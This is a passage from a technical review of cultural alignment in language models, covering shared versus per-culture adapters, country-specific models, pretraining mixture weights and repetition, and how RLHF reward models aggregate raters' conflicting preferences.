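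This was an easy test for a shared adapter. Every pair contrasted a local ending with a Western one, so the adapter learned much the same thing from all ten languages and never had to choose between a Korean ending and a Japanese one. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested several non-Western cultures against each other. A model's knowing that sikhye is Korean is also weak evidence that it can keep Korean views on marriage.

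### Nine countries, together and apart

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with values. They chose 62 WVS questions on which countries' most common answers differ, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement, such as one that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, using GPT-4o-mini to score each response against the relevant statements for a country: +1 if it supported at least one, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it did neither.

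The researchers trained nine models, each on 500 questions for a different country, and one joint model on all 4,500 questions. They repeated this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows averages over the nine countries.

| Test | SFT, separate | SFT, joint | Reinforcement learning, separate | Reinforcement learning, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to WVS answers (higher is better) | 75.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
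| Distance from Hofstede's country scores (lower is better) | 163.5 | 135.0 | 120.0 | 117.7 |
| Content moderation, such as detecting hate speech (higher is better) | 42.7 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 |

On the World Values Survey, joint supervised fine-tuning beat separate fine-tuning in all nine countries. Joint reinforcement learning beat separate reinforcement learning in all but Iraq, where similarity fell from 86.4 with separate training to 83.8 with joint training. Joint training did less well on the other tests. With reinforcement learning, the joint model was closer to Hofstede's scores in only four countries, and it was better at moderation only for Argentina and China.

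The joint model had nine times as many training examples, so part of its lead on the WVS may come from more training on questions about values. Xu, Leng and colleagues' CultureSPA experiment, in which one joint model narrowly beat 18 separate ones, had the same weakness. But the design is a reasonable test for interference. The researchers added other countries' examples without removing any of a country's own, as in the experiments that added text in new languages without removing any. If the countries had seriously interfered with one another, the joint model should have matched their survey answers less closely than the separate models did.

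The benefit was uneven, however, which the overall average doesn't show. With reinforcement learning, joint training raised similarity to the WVS by 4.8 points in the five countries that Zhao and colleagues class as high-resource, but by only 1.2 points in the four low-resource ones, partly because similarity fell in Iraq.

### The evidence for interference

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* and recommend a separate adapter for each culture. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on moderation tasks in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish, and Qwen2.5-7B on true-or-false questions about customs in five countries. As baselines, they fine-tuned the models on WVS answers, or an artificially expanded version of them, from either one culture or all five. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant cases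 a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

| Training data | Moderation, one culture | Moderation, all five | Customs, one culture | Customs, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS answers | 43.5 | 39.9 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| Expanded WVS answers | 47.9 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 54.0 |

Pooling the cultures raised the average score in three of the four comparisons. It lowered the score for individual cultures in 11 of 20 cases and raised it in nine. Some scores also varied between repeated runs, with standard deviations of up to 15 points. Zhang and colleagues are right that adding cultures doesn't always help, but such an even split is poor evidence that the cultures interfere with one another.

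The paper's own system, CultureManager, averaged 54.9 on moderation and 60.0 on customs, better than any of these baselines. For each culture, it uses GPT-4o to search the web for material and turn it into about 1,000 examples for training a separate adapter. These examples imitate the test tasks, whereas the baselines learned from survey questions, so CultureManager's lead doesn't show how much the separate adapters contributed.

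A closer test is an ablation in which the researchers trained one model on all of CultureManager's examples. This model did worse than the separate adapters, and the drop was larger than with the WVS data. But the tasks also differed by culture. The Turkish examples taught the model to detect spam and abuse, while the Spanish ones taught it to detect stereotypes and negative stances. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the variety of task formats, so the interference may have been between tasks as much as between cultures.

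Sun and colleagues' CuMA, which picks adapters according to the user's profile, is still the best evidence that separate parameters help with values. But much of its improvement in matching the spread of opinion remained when the router wasn't given the profile.

### Models built for one country

A country can also build a whole model of its own. Many such projects assume that a model trained on one culture's text inherits that culture's values, and *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it does. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites some support for this, a comparison by Karinshak and colleagues in which Chinese and American models each reflected some of their own country's values but were also similar in many ways.

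Models built for India have done worse. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with six general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They first placed the models on a world cultural map based on ten WVS questions. With ordinary prompts, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is, so the average American's answers would have predicted Indian values better than any of them.

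The researchers then scored each model on 94 opinion questions that Indians and Americans answer differently, from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). None leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model closest to India on the map, scored −0.22 and leaned further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the general model its developers started from.

Answers to one question suggest that "American" isn't quite the right description of Sarvam-M. Seventeen percent of Indians and 63 percent of Americans said military rule would be a "very bad" way to govern their country, while Sarvam-M gave that answer 98 percent of the time. The model is closer to Americans because it nearly always gives their most common answer, but it doesn't reproduce the disagreement within either country.

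Training models for India didn't reliably add knowledge of Indian customs either. The table compares four Indian models with the general models they were built from.

| General model → Indian model | Accuracy on Indian culture | Accuracy on American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
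| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

In another test, 115 Indians wrote short texts about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some with automatic suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Westernised or exoticised.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. At least four of the six Indian models inherited their pretraining from general models that weren't made for India. The results show that a separate copy of a model can keep the original's values even after developers adapt it to local languages, but not what would happen if someone pretrained a model mainly on text by Indians.

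Other tests favour cultural fine-tuning. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that culturally fine-tuned models scored 4% to 6% higher on a combined measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and had 18% fewer cultural failures. But automated judges did the scoring, and the test was in English. The paper's example of a good answer, on whether to serve alcohol at family gatherings, explains that practices vary and recommends respecting everyone's preferences. A model could give that answer to everyone without learning any culture's norms.

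### Whose values would a national model hold?

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset that allows a more direct comparison with people. More than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered questionnaires about their values and wrote responses to realistic dilemmas. One questionnaire measures the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include tradition, security and self-direction.

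The researchers tested general models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and regional ones such as Japan's LLM-jp and South Korea's EXAONE. They also fine-tuned and tested 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B, each for one of the four countries and on one of six existing datasets.

All three kinds of model came closer to the participants' answers on the Schwartz questionnaire when asked to play a member of the culture. But they still matched the full group of a country's participants substantially less well than random samples of that group did. The comparison favors the human samples, because each contained between 20% and 80% of the people in the group it was compared with. Even so, regional development and country-specific fine-tuning hadn't produced a good substitute for asking people.

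Differences within countries also make a national model hard to define. On the Schwartz questionnaire, which Yao and colleagues scored from 0 to 5, average scores differed by 0.306 between demographic groups in the same country and by 0.354 between countries. Small groups probably inflate the first figure, since an average over a few people varies more by chance. But that figure fits Taras and colleagues' finding that most variation in cultural values lies within countries.

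The models' role-playing generally matched adults aged 18 to 44 better than older ones and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. It was also nearly always closer to what participants thought their community believed than to their own beliefs. A separate model for Singapore could therefore underrepresent the country's minorities in favour of larger groups, just as a global model might underrepresent Singapore.

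### Choosing an adapter for each user

A system with separate adapters has to choose which one to use. CultureManager's router prompts the main model to identify the culture a text relates to, and uses no adapter if the answer is "Others". It chose correctly more than 95% of the time on most tasks but was less accurate on spam, which has less to do with culture. In the moderation tests, though, each culture had its own language, which made routing easy.

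Communities that share a language are harder to tell apart, and the router's mistakes affect small communities most. Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority and the router identifies members of both groups correctly 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 users, it gives the minority's adapter to 95 of the 100 minority users and 45 of the 900 majority users, so almost a third of the people who receive that adapter don't belong to the minority.

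Choosing a single adapter also ignores uncertainty about which community a user belongs to. In the earlier invented example, one community endorsed a norm 20% of the time and the other 80%. If a user is equally likely to belong to either, an ideal shared model endorses the norm half the time, with an average penalty of 0.69 per answer. A router that has to pick one adapter endorses it either 20% or 80% of the time, with an average penalty of 0.92.

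Defenders of separation can reply that a router can combine adapters instead of picking one. CuMA blends the outputs of two, and a system could weight them by how likely the user is to belong to each group. It could also let users choose, which avoids guessing but requires them to know they have a choice. Routing by user profile, as CuMA does, requires the company to hold details such as religion and age, which people in a persecuted minority may have good reason not to give.

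Even a correct guess can lead to a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which someone asks whether a person who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The researchers count this as a success because it matches the most common Iraqi survey answers. But Iraqis who ask this question may well have broken with their own families, and the answer gives them the majority's view on the point where they disagree with it. The supervised model for Iraq acknowledged that the person might feel conflicted, which the researchers see as diluting the culture's viewpoint.

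Lee and colleagues found that such habits spread when they left out the training objective for neutral sentences. The adapters then favoured local endings even in sentences with no cultural cue, with an average bias score of 37 instead of 50. Telling the original Llama model in the prompt that it had a particular cultural background caused a similar but weaker bias on neutral sentences, and hardly helped on those with a cultural cue. Training on both kinds of sentence largely solved the problem. An adapter for Iraq could likewise learn when being Iraqi is relevant if its training included cases where it isn't.

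To protect minorities within a country, developers could train adapters for smaller groups, but they would soon run out of data. Splitting the respondents in the seventh wave of the WVS by country, sex, three age bands and three levels of education would leave about 81 people per adapter on average, even without dividing them by religion or ethnicity. However, a national adapter doesn't have to represent only the majority. CultureRL's models learned one view per question because the researchers rewarded agreement with each country's most common answer. An adapter trained on individuals' answers, with details about each person, could in principle preserve their disagreements.

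The last drawback is lost transfer, because an adapter can't learn from the examples used to train another culture's adapter. Transfer between cultures may be why CultureRL's joint models did better on the WVS and why examples from one Arab country slightly helped with others. Separate adapters lose less of this transfer than separate models, because they still share everything the main model learned in pretraining. Each of CoCoA's adapters for Llama-3.1-8B has about 14 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model, so storing hundreds of them is practical. Developers can also correct one culture's adapter without changing the answers people in other cultures receive, which they can't guarantee when all cultures share the same parameters.

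## How the weights on training text change whose norms survive

Developers who keep a single shared model can still favour a small culture by changing the share of each kind of text in its pretraining data. These mixture weights affect which writers the model treats as likely when a text gives few clues about who wrote it, and they determine how much the model is trained to predict each community's text.

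In the first section's example of two invented communities, the larger endorses a norm 20% of the time and the smaller 80%. If the smaller community supplies 10% of the text, a faithful model endorses the norm 26% of the time by default. If a developer raises that community's weight to 34%, the default rises to 40%. The difference is larger when the asker's wording gives a weak clue to their community. If that wording is three times as common in the smaller community as in the larger one, the model would endorse the norm 35% of the time under the original weights and 56% under the new ones.

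Once the prompt makes clear who is asking, an ideal model's answer doesn't depend on the weights on its training text. But a real model may have been trained on too little of a community's text to learn its norms, however clearly a user identifies the community. Giving that text more weight could then help by training the model on it more.

### Four ways to set the weights

The simplest scheme keeps the *natural proportions* of the available text, which can be extremely uneven. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that mC4, a widely used web corpus, has over 92,000 times as much text in English as in Yoruba.

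*Temperature sampling* flattens these proportions. If language i supplies a share qᵢ of the available text, its share of training becomes

pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the shares stay the same, and as T grows they approach equality. This temperature is unrelated to the setting that controls how a finished model picks its answers. Conneau and colleagues' 100-language model and Google's mT5 both used T = 3.33. With that value and mT5's training length of a trillion tokens, a model is trained on the smallest corpora in mC4 more than 100 times over.

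Chung and colleagues designed *UniMax* to prevent this. The developer sets a total budget and a maximum number of readings, N, and the algorithm works through the languages from the smallest to the largest. At each step, it divides the remaining budget equally among the languages without an allocation. A language with enough text to fill its share in N readings gets the full share. Otherwise, it gets N readings of all its text, and the unused part of its share goes to the larger languages.

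Suppose that three languages have 90, 9 and 1 billion unique tokens and that the developer trains on 100 billion. Temperature sampling with T = 3.3 raises the shares 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 to the power 1/3.3, giving 0.969, 0.482 and 0.248. Dividing by their sum gives 57%, 28% and 15%. UniMax with N = 4 reads each corpus at most four times. An equal split would give each language 33.3 billion tokens, but the smallest corpus can supply only 4 billion. Splitting the remaining 96 billion equally would give the other two languages 48 billion each, but the middle corpus can supply only 36 billion, so the largest gets 60 billion.

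| Scheme | Largest corpus (90 billion) | Middle corpus (9 billion) | Smallest corpus (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 90 billion, read once | 9 billion, read once | 1 billion, read once |
| Temperature sampling, T = 3.3 | 57 billion, 0.6 readings | 28 billion, 3.2 readings | 15 billion, about 15 readings |
| UniMax, at most 4 readings | 60 billion, 0.7 readings | 36 billion, 4 readings | 4 billion, 4 readings |
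| Equal shares | 33 billion, 0.4 readings | 33 billion, 3.7 readings | 33 billion, 33 readings |

Chung and colleagues compared the schemes on models with up to 13 billion parameters, limiting UniMax to one pass through each corpus. UniMax beat temperature sampling at T = 3.33 on a test of question answering, even in Swahili, which got less training under UniMax. English made up 47.7% of the training under natural proportions and about 1% under UniMax, yet the English results differed by only about 1%. Under temperature sampling, the largest model clearly overfitted its Yoruba text, learning those particular pages at the expense of predicting new ones. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting. These tests covered question answering and translation, so they don't show which scheme best preserves norms.

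*Minimax* training lets the model's errors set the weights. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for its loss on group g. The usual method is *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). At each step, it multiplies every group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η controls the speed of change, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the three languages start with equal weights and have losses of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.6. With η = 1, a single step changes the weights to 18%, 29% and 53%. If they stayed there, the model would read the smallest corpus 53 times.

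Hershcovich and colleagues suggest that developers could apply methods like group DRO to cultures as well as languages, though they cite a study in which group DRO did not help with Creole languages, which have little text. Loss is also an imperfect measure of how well a model has learned a group's norms. It may be high because the group's writing is varied or because the tokenizer splits its words into many pieces.

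Minimax can even lead a model to blend two groups. If a model can't tell the invented communities apart, it has to predict one rate of support for both, and 50% gives the lowest worst-case loss. Compared with the natural 26%, predicting 50% reduces the smaller community's loss from 1.14 to 0.69 and raises the larger one's from 0.51 to 0.69. The loss is then the same for both communities, but the prediction describes neither of them well.

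### What repeated text is worth

A developer who gives a small language more weight than its natural share soon has to repeat its text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much this helps. They estimated the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as a repeated corpus:

D′ = U + U R\* (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

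In this formula, U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of readings after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Text read up to four times is nearly as useful as the same amount of fresh text. After that, each reading adds less, and repetition can't make a corpus worth more than about 16 times its size in fresh text. In the example, temperature sampling makes the model read 14.6 billion tokens from the smallest corpus, which are worth about 9.9 billion fresh ones. UniMax makes it read 4 billion, which are worth 3.7 billion. By this formula, the heavier repetition under temperature sampling wastes computation but still teaches the model more about the small language than UniMax does.

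The formula can't represent repetition that does harm, however. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with a single reading of the same text, and in about a quarter of the comparisons the repetition made the model worse. A second reading was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after about

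2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

readings, where D is the total number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. That is four or five readings for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

Larger models can be trained on a fixed corpus fewer times before their performance declines. With 1 billion unique tokens, the size of the smallest corpus in the example, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 readings, and a model with 2 billion parameters did best after fewer than 4. The 15 readings from temperature sampling would therefore suit the first model but be far too many for the second.

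That comparison is too pessimistic for a multilingual model, because Chai and Xiong trained their models only on the repeated corpus. When they repeated only part of the training text, the harm was about a quarter of what their formula for repeating a whole corpus implied. They also trained without weight decay, a common technique that reduces overfitting. And a developer working with Yoruba has to choose between repeating Yoruba text and using text in another language, not between repeated and fresh Yoruba text.

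Training on each chunk of text several times in a row was also much worse than repeating the whole corpus. Developers could repeat predictable text, such as computer code, fewer times than books without harming the model. A language whose websites are mostly standard forms and templates may therefore gain less from repetition than one with many novels.

Repeating text doesn't add the norms of people who didn't write it, and loss doesn't measure this further limit. If the few people who publish in a small language are mostly urban and educated, giving their text extra weight amplifies their opinions along with the language.

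### The mixtures that developers publish

Few developers disclose how much of their training text is in each language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) therefore estimates the shares by generating 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt and counting how many are in each language. This method assumes that a model's output has the same mix of languages as its training text.

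Llama 2 is one of the few well-known models with published language shares. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) reports that English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text, and copies that share in a mixture of eleven languages used in Southeast Asia. English would have made up 94.3% of the mixture under natural proportions, so a mild temperature of 1.21 was enough to reach 89.7%. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.3, equivalent to T = 3.33, which reduces English to 19.4% of training with 12 languages, 9.9% with 50 and 5.7% with 200.

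*Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model with unusually broad language coverage. Its pretraining text includes 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it isn't in English. Its post-training covers about 150 languages, so most of the pretraining languages play no part in teaching it how to answer users. The developers released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, and outsiders can inspect its training data and code, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where they trained it.

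*MrBERT* (2026) gives a full count of pretraining tokens by language for a model that analyses text in European languages but doesn't generate it. English accounts for 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%. Spanish has 524 billion, three times as many as German and over 550 times as many as Welsh, which has 0.95 billion. Because the count is only by language, it doesn't show how much of the Spanish text comes from Bolivia, or from Bolivians who disagree with most other Bolivians.

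### How frequency shapes cultural answers

The best evidence connecting a model's cultural answers to its pretraining text concerns food and clothing rather than values. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, an open model with a searchable corpus. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Malaysian. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times, and they did the same for clothing.

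Their method, MEMOED, traces each item in the answers back to the corpus. A document counts as evidence linking a food to Malaysia if it mentions both close enough together and refers to Malaysia at least as often as to all other cultures combined. If it refers to Malaysia less often, but at least half as often, it counts only if the two mentions are within two sentences of each other. The researchers then calculated what fraction of all documents mentioning the food were evidence for each culture. If one culture's fraction was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classified the food as *memorised* for that culture.

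| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures with at least one memorised item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Average number of memorised items per culture | about 11 | about 2 |
| Share of answers with memorised items | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of answers with items that the model gave to over half the cultures | 79.2% | 91.1% |

Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. About 42% of the answers about Mexican food contained memorised items, compared with none of those about Trinidadian food. Most answers were items the model produced for almost any culture, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Nearly all the clothes of this kind appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones. The model also attributed some cultures' items to others, such as kimonos to Koreans, and these items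 tended to come from cultures with more text.

This resembles majority anchoring, since a very common answer displaces distinctive ones. But a common answer isn't necessarily wrong. A Malaysian neighbour probably is wearing a shirt, and a model that portrayed every Malaysian in traditional dress would be stereotyping.

MEMOED also misses items that several cultures share, because each culture's link to an item makes the others stand out less. If two cultures have equally strong links to an item, neither can reach the threshold unless the model also produced the item for about 15 others. An item that the model produced for only six or seven cultures can't reach it, even if every relevant document is about just one of them. This may be why Li and colleagues classify the hijab as memorised for Iran but not for Saudi Arabia. The counts of memorised items are therefore probably too low, especially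 for cultures with many similar neighbours.

The results are also correlations from one model. They fit the idea that rare cultures need more text, but Li and colleagues didn't test this by retraining the model with more such text.

### Choosing different text instead of more

If it is difficult to add more text from a culture, a developer might look for text from which a model learns more about that culture per page. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, looked for signs of such text in fine-tuning data. They used 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, including news, exam questions and social media posts. They measured features of each dataset, such as the variety of its vocabulary and how similar its examples were in meaning, and combined them into three scores. They then fine-tuned three language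 models on each dataset and tested the models' knowledge of the corresponding culture's customs, values and norms.

No score predicted cultural performance across languages and models. Some correlations reached 0.85, but the researchers calculated over 100 for Arabic alone, so chance would produce a few strong ones.

In a fairer follow-up test, they trained models on examples from selected datasets that were at the high or low end of each score, and compared them with models trained on equally many random examples. Over 270 comparisons, the selected examples did better 85 times, worse 62 times and equally well 123 times. The clearest success was in Japanese, where choosing examples with high values of a score based mainly on similarity of meaning helped in 8 of 15 cases and hurt in one. In Arabic, choosing examples from either the high or the low end of one score beat random selection, which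 is hard to explain if the property that score measures is what helps.

Masoud and colleagues conclude that the best data depends on the language and the model. Removing text from dominant cultures doesn't reliably preserve diversity either, since the models Zhang, Xu and Zhang fine-tuned without American and Australian answers still lost it.

### What weights cannot fix

Mixture weights only multiply text that a developer has already collected and sorted, so they also multiply its faults. An audit that Chung and colleagues cite found that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were proper Marathi, and half were in other languages. Doubling the weight on "Marathi" would therefore mostly add text that isn't proper Marathi.

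Filtering happens before weighting and can remove a community's text altogether. Hershcovich and colleagues point to an English corpus whose obscenity filter disproportionately removed text by and about African Americans and LGBTQ+ people. In mC4, some entries on the banned-word lists matched parts of harmless Chinese words, and removing those entries more than doubled the amount of Chinese text.

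Translated text adds training data in a language without adding its speakers' views. Hershcovich and colleagues mention a set of common-sense questions that assume familiarity with jalapeños and trick-or-treating. If a developer translated these questions into Swahili, a model trained on them would get more practice with Swahili grammar and more exposure to American customs. Choenni and colleagues' Bible verses had the same limitation.

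Even original text about a culture may come from outsiders. A travel writer describing dinner in Kuala Lumpur has more reason to call it Malaysian than a resident does. Documents that mention a culture by name, the kind that MEMOED counts, therefore probably overrepresent visitors and restaurant critics. In Li and colleagues' sample of documents that mention kimonos, Japan and South Korea, typical words included "asian", "traditional" and "fashion", which suggests that many of the documents were written for foreigners. A developer who gave such pages more weight might strengthen the culture's stereotype instead of its norms.

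Weighting text by language also can't help a minority that writes in the majority's language. To give that minority's text more weight, the developer would have to label text by community. Hershcovich and colleagues note that broad labels, such as "Spanish speakers", hide minorities, while very narrow ones threaten people's privacy.

Developers also have to decide what equal treatment means. UniMax moves languages towards equal shares, so a language with 100,000 speakers could get as much weight as one with 100 million, if it had enough text. Chung and colleagues suggest exploring weighting each speaker equally instead. This would correct for some groups publishing more than others but still leave small groups with small shares.

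### A controlled pretraining test

Researchers have not yet run the experiment needed to find out whether weights change whose norms survive. They would have to pretrain models that differ only in how heavily each culture's text is weighted, and then measure the models' values.

The test would need text reliably labelled by origin. Mukherjee and colleagues' news articles, labelled by country, could be a starting point. Researchers would vary one community's weight in two ways. In some runs, they would replace other communities' text with more of that community's text, keeping the total amount of text fixed. In others, they would keep the community's text the same and add text from communities that disagree with it, which would isolate interference.

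The three main views predict different results. If joint training dilutes minorities, adding other communities' text should pull the model's answers away from a community's views even when the prompt identifies that community. If one model can hold many value systems, its default answers should follow the weights on the training text, while its answers for an identified community stay accurate. If post-training determines which values dominate, models trained with different weights should give different default answers at first and similar ones after the same post-training. Researchers would need to test every model before and after post-training, with and without identifying the community, and compare the answers with the full range of opinion in that community.

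Small pilot experiments could easily mislead them. In the three-language example, a pilot with a tenth of the budget would read the smallest corpus only 1.5 times at a 15% share, instead of 15 times, and so miss the effects of repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, propose shrinking every corpus by the same factor as the budget. If T is the full training budget, h a corpus's share, n its size and S the factor, the number of readings stays the same:

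(T/S × h) / (n/S) = T × h / n.

They tested this by predicting the best mix of web text and a small, high-quality corpus. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, one ordinary pilot with a sixteenth of the budget missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, while a pilot with matched repetition missed it by 10. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the ordinary pilot came closer, so matching repetition seems to matter mainly for larger models. Shrinking a corpus also removes authors, so researchers testing norms would need to sample widely to keep the same range of opinion.

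Changing only part of the training takes less compute. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for models whose developers saved copies at intervals during pretraining. Researchers choose test questions, find related documents in the text the model was trained on between two saved copies, and edit or replace those documents. They then repeat that stretch of training from the earlier copy with the new text and compare the result with the original later copy. In one study, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents about certain professions to see how this affected gender bias.

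To adapt this to values, researchers could replace one community's articles about divorce with another's and then ask the model about divorce. The right articles would be hard to find. Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing ways of identifying relevant documents only partly explain a model's knowledge and biases, and a community's view of divorce may come through in novels and obituaries that never discuss it directly. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that text has more influence when it comes late in training, so a late swap could exaggerate the effect the same text would have if it were spread over a whole run.

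Biderman and colleagues also warn that findings can change with the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training text. A full test with three weights, both ways of varying them and three seeds would take 18 pretraining runs. That is expensive but feasible for academics, since Foroutan and colleagues trained ten models with 3 billion parameters to compare different numbers of languages.

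## How post-training combines the preferences of different groups

Developers weight each community's text in pretraining, and they face a similar choice in post-training, when people rate the model's responses. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% prefer another. Even if nobody decides how much the 45%'s preference should count, the training method determines it, and researchers can work out the result.

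### How a reward model counts votes

In RLHF, the reward model gives every answer a score, r. The usual method assumes that a rater picks answer a over answer b with probability

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 55% of raters choose a over b, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

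The reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it can't represent two groups that want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. A rater's culture is hidden context whenever developers pool ratings anonymously. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can learn any set of scores.

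This differs from majority rule. In an invented example, someone asks whether to move out of their parents' home before marrying, and raters compare three answers.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Move out | Talk it over | Stay |
| 25% | Stay | Talk it over | Move out |
| 20% | Talk it over | Stay | Move out |

"Move out" wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. "Talk it over" wins 45% against "move out" and 75% against "stay", for an average of 60%. "Stay" averages 35%. The reward model therefore gives "talk it over" the highest score, although only a fifth of the raters ranked it first and a majority preferred "move out". Without "stay" among the candidates, "move out" would have won by 55 to 45. Pooled preferences can produce either a bland compromise or the majority's answer, depending on which answers raters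 see.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose 20% of all raters, drawn from those who favour moving out, falsely say that they prefer "stay" to "talk it over". The average for "talk it over" then falls to 50%, and "move out" wins.

The count also doesn't reflect how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes an answer 0.1 points less useful to 80% of users and 1 point more useful to the other 20%. Answers that mention the grants are then 0.12 points more useful on average but lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the assistant to leave the grants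 out.

Pooling doesn't always fail this way. If the hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way, the scores usually rank answers by their average usefulness. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

Researchers have proposed that reward models learn a range of scores for each answer, which at least shows where raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness ratings, 77% with only the harmlessness ratings, and 53% with both. A developer could use the same measure to find questions that divide cultures. However, the researchers suggest using it to avoid answers that might score very badly with some raters, which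 would favour bland answers on those questions.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

Once the reward model has its scores, RLHF trains the main model to earn high ones, with a penalty for moving away from the base model it started from. Dierking and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy, meaning the model's probabilities for its answers, that best balances the two:

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(β r(y)) / Σ π₀(y′) e^(β r(y′)).

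Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The *inverse temperature*, β, is larger when the penalty is weaker, and is the reciprocal of the β in the DPO loss. With two answers, training multiplies the base model's odds by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores.

The table shows what happens to a base model that starts with even odds, if the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly.

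| Inverse temperature | Majority answer, raters split 55 to 45 | Majority answer, raters split 75 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 99.998% |
| 20 | 98% | Over 99.999% |

At an inverse temperature of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At 20, it gives the answer preferred by the 45% minority about one time in 50. The formula gives the best possible solution to the problem the developer set, so this result isn't a failure of training, and a more thorough optimiser would only bring the model closer to it.

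The base model's preferences also carry over. If it already gave the majority's answer 80% of the time, a 55 to 45 split among raters would raise that to 83% at an inverse temperature of 1 and 97% at 10. The imbalances from pretraining and among raters therefore multiply.

Real reward models may learn much smaller gaps. When Dierking and colleagues simulated raters split 55 to 45 on cultural dilemmas, the typical gap was 0.01 or less, not 0.20. They trained each reward model for only six or seven updates, which may explain the difference. With a gap of 0.01, an inverse temperature of 10 would raise a 50% probability only to about 52.5%, while 1,000, the highest setting they tried, would raise it above 99.99%. The model actually reached only 70%, partly because the reward model had scored the wrong side higher on many questions. One therefore can't tell much about amplification from the inverse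 temperature without also knowing the size of the gaps.

### When outvoting a minority lowers average welfare

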